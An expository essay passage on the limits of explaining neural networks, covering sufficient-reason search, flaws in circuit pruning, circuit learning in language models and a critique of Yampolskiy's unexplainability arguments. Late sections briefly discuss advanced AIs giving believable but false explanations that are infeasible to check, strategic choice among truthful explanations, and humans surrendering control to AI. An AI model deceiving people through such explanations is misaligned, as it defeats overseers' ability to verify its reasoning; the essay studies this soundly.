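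On breast cancer data, the new algorithm took 36 seconds to find the smallest reasons, which had 4.0 features on average. The usual method, which drops features one at a time, took 635 seconds and kept 16.6 features. On home-equity loan data, the new algorithm was slower, taking 318 seconds against 146 and 250 for two versions of the usual method. Its reasons were again shorter, with 5.6 features against 15.6 and 9.5.

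Bassan and colleagues then replaced the verifier with 1,000 evenly spaced test values for each query. This cut the time to between five and seven seconds and produced even shorter reasons, but most of them were too short. The verifier could confirm only 31% of them on one credit data set and 25% on the home-equity data. The test values can miss a dip in the function between two neighbouring values, and a deep enough dip reverses the decision.

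### Why pruned circuits look better than they are

Many circuit-finding methods start with the whole network and remove one component at a time as long as the output stays close to the original. Hadad and colleagues give a network of three units for which this fails completely. For an input $x$ between 0 and 1, the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x) + x = x.$$

Setting the first unit to zero leaves $-x + x = 0$. Without the second unit, the output is $2x$, and without the third it is 0. Removing any one unit changes the output, so pruning keeps all three, although the third alone is enough. The network can have any number of these cancelling pairs. With 50 pairs, pruning keeps 101 units when one is enough.

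Pruning can get stuck because adding a unit to a working circuit can break it. In the three-unit network, the third unit works alone but not together with the second. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a stricter test if the units can take any combination of their individual values. The test requires the circuit to keep working whatever values the removed units take from other inputs in a region. Under these conditions, pruning ends with a circuit from which no group of units can be removed. But the first two units of the three-unit network are always equal, so the units cannot take every combination of values, and pruning gets stuck there under the stricter test as well.

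A second weakness is that a circuit that matches the network on the tested inputs may not match it on nearby ones. Hadad and colleagues compared ordinary pruning, which checks three inputs at a time, with a version that uses a verifier to check a small neighbourhood around each input. They used three image classifiers and a network that helps steer a taxiing aircraft, and found at least 100 circuits for each network.

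| Network | Components | Kept by ordinary pruning | Circuits that hold nearby | Kept by certified pruning | Time for certified pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Small colour images | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 180 s |

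Ordinary pruning took less than half a second per circuit. All the certified circuits hold throughout the neighbourhoods, and on average they have only one to three more components than the pruned ones. A wrong circuit therefore looks much like a right one, because it is about the same size and passes the same tests.

Work by Adolfi and colleagues helps explain why such heuristics partly succeed. For known inputs, a binary search over the order of removals is sure to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which passes every test and contains at least one indispensable part. The search needs only about seven checks for 72 filters. It does not guarantee that the circuit will work on inputs the researcher did not try.

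### From small networks to language models

All of these programs solved useful instances despite the worst-case hardness. Hadad and colleagues also showed that some of their circuits were the smallest possible. They looked for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network, since every working circuit must contain at least one member of each such group. Finding the fewest components that include a member of every group is NP-complete, but an existing solver could do this for the digit network. The answer is a lower limit on the size of any circuit that passes the stricter test, and in some runs the pruned circuit had exactly that size.

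The networks were tiny, however. Certified pruning of the 72-filter network took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, a network with a million components would take more than a year, even if each check were no harder. Verifiers are improving quickly and can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but Hadad and colleagues still list transformers, the architecture of language models, among the major challenges.

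Researchers who study language models mostly use heuristics instead. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) record the activity of a model's components on many inputs and use regression to predict each component from a few earlier ones. The links that the regression keeps form the circuit. On 17 small transformers with known circuits, the method averaged 3.2 errors per circuit. A leading method that estimates the effect of altering each component averaged 3.0 but took three times as long. About four fifths of the new method's errors were missing links.

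A link can also be misleading, because the method observes activity without altering it. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, it connected a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. They warn against treating link strengths as exact causal effects.

The group, which includes researchers at IBM Research, also tried a practical task that required neither an exact explanation nor a smallest one. They trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using the internal activity of Gemma-2-9B, a language model with nine billion parameters. Profession correlated with gender in the training data, and the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers ranked the model's internal features by their influence on the prediction,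 picked out by hand those that seemed to concern gender, and switched them off. Finding the features took under two minutes. On test data without the correlation, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, and to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier.

This is good evidence that an incomplete explanation can be useful, but weaker evidence for circuits, because the task used features from only one layer. A simpler method that trains a classifier on a few selected features reached 95.0%.

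Yin and colleagues could tolerate missing some gender features, or removing a few harmless ones, because they could check directly on test data whether the repair had worked. A bank that tells an applicant "your income and your guarantor settle the matter" is making a claim about cases that nobody has tested. The reason it gives must therefore be sufficient in all of those cases, though including an unnecessary feature would do little harm. A developer who wants to show that a circuit accounts for a model's behaviour on every possible input needs the same kind of guarantee, which a larger sample of test inputs cannot provide.

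## Yampolskiy's arguments that advanced AI cannot be explained

### The two claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that some decisions have no adequate explanation at all, whereas the proofs of intractability concern how long a computer would need to find or check an explanation. By his definition, an intelligent system is unexplainable if certain of its decisions cannot be given an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of certain decisions.

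Yampolskiy's definitions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility overlap. If no human can completely understand any accurate explanation of a decision, no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible. He uses "unexplainability" mainly for limits on what an AI can express and "incomprehensibility" for limits on what its audience can understand.

Yampolskiy is mostly concerned with superintelligent systems acting in new and unrestricted domains. He accepts that a tic-tac-toe program is fully explainable and expects a spectrum of systems in between, so he only has to show that some decisions are unexplainable. But he claims that these decisions are unexplainable "even in principle", which is stronger than claiming that their explanations are hard to find.

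### Leaving out 98 features

Yampolskiy imagines a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages based on 100 features. Reporting every feature and weight would be exact but useless, since it would only copy the model. He argues that naming only the one or two most important features, though easy to follow, would be inaccurate because the other features also contributed and the decision could have been different without them.

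Naming only two features can be accurate or inaccurate, depending on what the lender claims about them. It would be false to say that only these two features played any part, but it could be exactly true that the lender approves anyone who has them, whatever the other 98 are. In the loan model, C contributed to the approval, with a SHAP value of 1/12, yet A and B guarantee approval without it. A two-feature sufficient reason, when one exists, is a fully accurate statement about that decision that anyone can understand.

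Some decisions have no short sufficient reason. Suppose a model approves an applicant if an odd number of 100 features are present. Changing any one feature reverses the decision, so the only sufficient reason is the full set of 100. SHAP values are no more helpful, because every feature of an approved applicant gets the same value, 1/200. This happens because the average output stays at 1/2 until the last feature is revealed. A decision tree for this model needs $2^{100}$ leaves, because every path has to test every feature.

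But a short rule, "approve if the number of features present is odd", describes the model exactly on every input and is easy to apply. A decision can therefore have an accurate and comprehensible explanation even if it has no short sufficient reason. Yampolskiy also argues that rewriting a network as a huge tree of "if" statements would make it readable but not understandable. That is true of the tree, but the same model may have a description that is easier to understand, as in this example.

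Yampolskiy could reply that a trained mortgage network is unlikely to follow such a neat rule. He may well be right, but the mortgage example does not show this.

A stronger objection to short explanations, made by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) in *Impossibility Results in AI*, is that many simplified explanations can fit the same decision, and whoever gives the explanation chooses among them. Our bank could truthfully cite either {A,B} or {A,C}. If the law prohibited it from considering C, it would have a motive to mention only {A,B}. Brcic and Yampolskiy sketch a proof that a dishonest decision-maker gains more from this freedom the better it can predict how the person checking the explanation will react. This is a good reason to ask for more than one explanation, though each may still be accurate.

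### Explanation as compression

Yampolskiy's second argument treats explanation as lossless compression. He says a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Any combination of model and input can be written as a long number, and some numbers have no shorter description, so he concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

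The counting argument behind this is correct. There are $2^N$ strings of $N$ bits but only $2^N - 1$ shorter strings, so no method can give every $N$-bit string its own shorter description. Most strings are nearly incompressible, because any given method can shorten fewer than one in a thousand by more than ten bits.

However, a trained model's weights can have a short exact description, because they come from a training process and are not picked at random. Yampolskiy cites a Go program that reached superhuman strength without human knowledge, by playing against itself. If someone trained such a program on hardware that gave reproducible results, the rules of Go, the training code and the random seed would together determine all its millions of weights. That description would not explain why the program made a particular move, so a model can be highly compressible and still be hard to understand.

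Yampolskiy also requires an explanation to preserve only what is relevant to one decision, but the number in his argument encodes everything in the model and the input. A sufficient reason can be short because most of the model is irrelevant to what it guarantees.

Yampolskiy considers whether an AI could make only decisions it can explain, and replies that it would then no longer be making the best decisions. This reply assumes that some of the best decisions have no short explanation, which is what he was trying to prove.

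Two recent papers turn the idea into theorems. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function that stands in for the model. Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that any markedly simpler stand-in must differ from the model on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the stand-in's short program would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple.

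This proof is correct, but the theorem holds even if the stand-in differs from the model on only one of the $2^{100}$ possible inputs, so the stand-in could still match the model on every applicant the bank ever sees. The theorem also has no bearing on whether a single decision has an exact explanation.

Rao also states a stronger theorem, that any explanation of a random function of $n$ yes/no features is almost certain to be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs if it is noticeably shorter than the full table of $2^n$ outputs. This is false as stated, because a table that lists the first 60% of the outputs and answers "no" for the rest is wrong on only about 20% of inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18% of the full table's length. But a random function is a poor model of a trained network, because its outputs on some inputs give no information about its outputs on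 others, so no amount of training data would let a network predict it on new cases.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) supplies the premise that Yampolskiy's argument lacks. It proves that four conditions cannot all hold: the environment is complex, the AI performs well, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can calculate the AI's output probabilities from it to any desired precision.

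Let $|e|$ be the length in bits of such an explanation for input $x$, and let $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the AI gives to the correct output $y$. Let $C(y \mid x)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$. Leaving out a constant and a logarithmic term, their inequality is

$$|e| - \log_2 Q(y \mid x) \ge C(y \mid x).$$

The explanation provides the probabilities, and a standard code can then identify $y$ with about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ more bits. The explanation and the code together form a program that produces $y$ from $x$, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest such program. If the AI performs well, $Q(y \mid x)$ is high and the code is short, so the explanation must make up nearly all of the length.

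For a mortgage decision, the inequality requires only a very short explanation, because a tiny program can print "yes". Even for longer outputs, $C(y \mid x)$ is never much greater than the length of $y$, since a program can contain the output. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation of a one-page answer to be much longer than a page. It can require longer explanations for outputs such as detailed images.

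Suzuki and Wang also acknowledge that nobody can realistically calculate how complex a real environment is. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing have no short solution, citing the poor performance of text generation before large language models. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for an application. Seven years after Yampolskiy's paper, they still considered it unsettled whether a completely faithful and interpretable explanation was possible in principle.

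### The limits of human understanding

Yampolskiy argues that people will not be able to understand advanced AI, mainly because human minds are limited. He notes that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He also points out that adults give five-year-olds simplified answers about where babies come from, and that universities test applicants because some subjects demand more ability than others. He expects the gap between a superintelligence and the smartest human to be at least as large as the gap between an adult and a child. He predicts that people will be unable to understand concepts that require an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored that high, and suspects that the real limit is much lower.

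In the Future of Life Institute interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy adds that more time would not solve the problem, because what matters is "overall complexity". He grants that written notes, computers and narrow AI systems let people understand more than they could unaided, and that a simplified explanation may leave out little of importance if the explainer is only slightly more capable than the listener.

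Some explanations are plausibly too hard for any human to understand, but these observations don't prove it. Short-term memory limits how much a person can consider at once, yet mathematicians follow proofs with thousands of steps by taking a few at a time. IQ is a poor measure of the barrier because it ranks people against each other. We could infer how rare a person with an IQ of 250 would be, since that score is ten standard deviations above the average, but not which concepts they could understand.

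The hardness theorems do not support either side here, because they concern the computation needed to find an explanation, not whether a person can understand it. A sufficient reason with only two features may be infeasible to find, even though someone could read it in seconds. A complete record of a network's calculation is easy to produce, but nobody could understand it. Brcic and Yampolskiy remark that these limits on human understanding do not seem to be well researched or measured.

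Other writers are more hopeful than Yampolskiy. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a machine uses but people do not already understand. It conjectures a "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", but leaves the arguments for and against it to future work. Buchholz's *Explaining Artificial Intelligence* also reaches relatively optimistic conclusions, through a philosophical analysis of opacity and explanation. How many alien concepts people could learn is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

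### Gödel's theorem

In his first incompleteness theorem, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy regards the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. He maps decisions onto statements about numbers and explanations onto proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation.

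However, if the question is why a model returned a certain output, a proof always exists. The model reached its output in a finite number of steps, each following from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a record of those steps proves that the model returns this output on this input. Incompleteness does not affect such statements, because basic arithmetic can prove every true statement that a particular program stops with a particular output. The record may still be too long for anyone to read.

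Incompleteness could matter only if the question is whether the AI's decision was right. Suppose an AI says that a certain program will run forever. Its answer might be true but unprovable from the usual axioms, but the record of its calculation would still show how it reached that answer. Even this problem doesn't arise in chess, because the game is finite and an exhaustive search would settle any position.

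Yampolskiy says he is not claiming that the mapping preserves the meaning of the decisions, but his argument works only if it does. If we assigned an unprovable statement to our applicant's loan approval, "anyone with a steady income and a guarantor gets approved" would still explain the approval as well as before.

He also cites a theorem by Charlesworth that no agent can comprehend itself, and infers that no agent can explain itself either. In that theorem, comprehending a system means being able to produce correct proofs about it, including proofs about whether programs halt. An agent could fail this demanding test and still correctly explain one of its decisions.

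### The status of the claims

In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy mark both unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven. They note that Yampolskiy's 2019 arguments rely on equating explanation with proof, on a vague definition of understanding as checking a proof, and on a notion of accuracy with no specified standard to measure an explanation against.

This last omission affects the mortgage example. A sufficient reason can be 100% accurate about which features guarantee the outcome, but it does not describe the network's calculation. Elsewhere in the survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy count an explanation as perfectly correct only if it is the complete record of the calculation or something equivalent. Under that standard, every simplification is inaccurate by definition, and the only open question is whether people can understand complete records.

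A standard of 100% accuracy also means that the success of approximate methods doesn't refute Yampolskiy. A SHAP value that is correct to within 0.01 doesn't meet the standard, and neither does a circuit that matches a network only on the tested inputs. But failing to meet a standard matters less in practice the stricter the standard is. In the 2021 interview, the host, Lucas Perry, observed that children can be well cared for by adults whose decisions they only partly understand. Yampolskiy agreed that people could rely on a wiser AI in this way, but replied that they would have surrendered control to it. A perfect explanation would not necessarily remove that concern, which is about who holds power.

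The survey classifies both claims under deduction, alongside the results of Gödel and Turing, rather than under intractability. Its intractability entries cover topics such as learning, ethics and proofs too long for a person to check, but not the difficulty of explaining a model.

Yampolskiy returns to the same themes in *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), which has a chapter called "Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility". The publisher announced the book under the headline "There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled" and reported his view that nobody should develop AI without proof that people can control it. It is reasonable to argue that developers should bear this burden of proof, but a lack of proof that people can control AI does not show that control or explanation is impossible.

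In the Future of Life Institute interview, Yampolskiy cites Alan Turing's work on the halting problem as a model for his own. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The networks in the hardness proofs always stop, and they have a finite number of possible inputs. If a network has 100 yes/no features, a computer could in principle answer any question about its outputs by running it on all $2^{100}$ inputs, so the obstacle for these networks is the amount of computation required.

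### Where the hardness theorems help him

Yampolskiy writes that an AI would have trouble explaining its decisions even to another AI, and may not itself understand how it makes a particular decision. The hardness theorems support a version of this better than his own arguments do. The theorems assume that the explainer has all the network's weights, and they place no limit on its intelligence. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a smallest sufficient reason for every decision of every network, or even check every proposed reason. This also holds when the network is part of the AI doing the explaining.

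Faster hardware would help little, because a computer a million times faster could search the subsets of only about 20 more features in the same time. An AI could therefore make a decision instantly but be unable to find a short, exact reason for it, even if one exists.

The difficulty of checking explanations also supports Yampolskiy's warning that advanced AIs could give people believable but false ones. If an AI falsely claims that two features guarantee an approval, finding a counterexample could, in the worst case, require an infeasible amount of computation.

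These hardness results do not make a decision unexplainable "even in principle". A smallest sufficient reason always exists, because the full set of features is sufficient, and trying every set of features against every possible input would eventually find one. A hardness theorem also cannot identify any particular decision as unexplainable, because for any single decision some program simply prints a correct smallest reason, even if nobody knows which program. Hardness arises only when one algorithm has to handle an unlimited range of models and inputs, whereas Yampolskiy's claim is about individual decisions.
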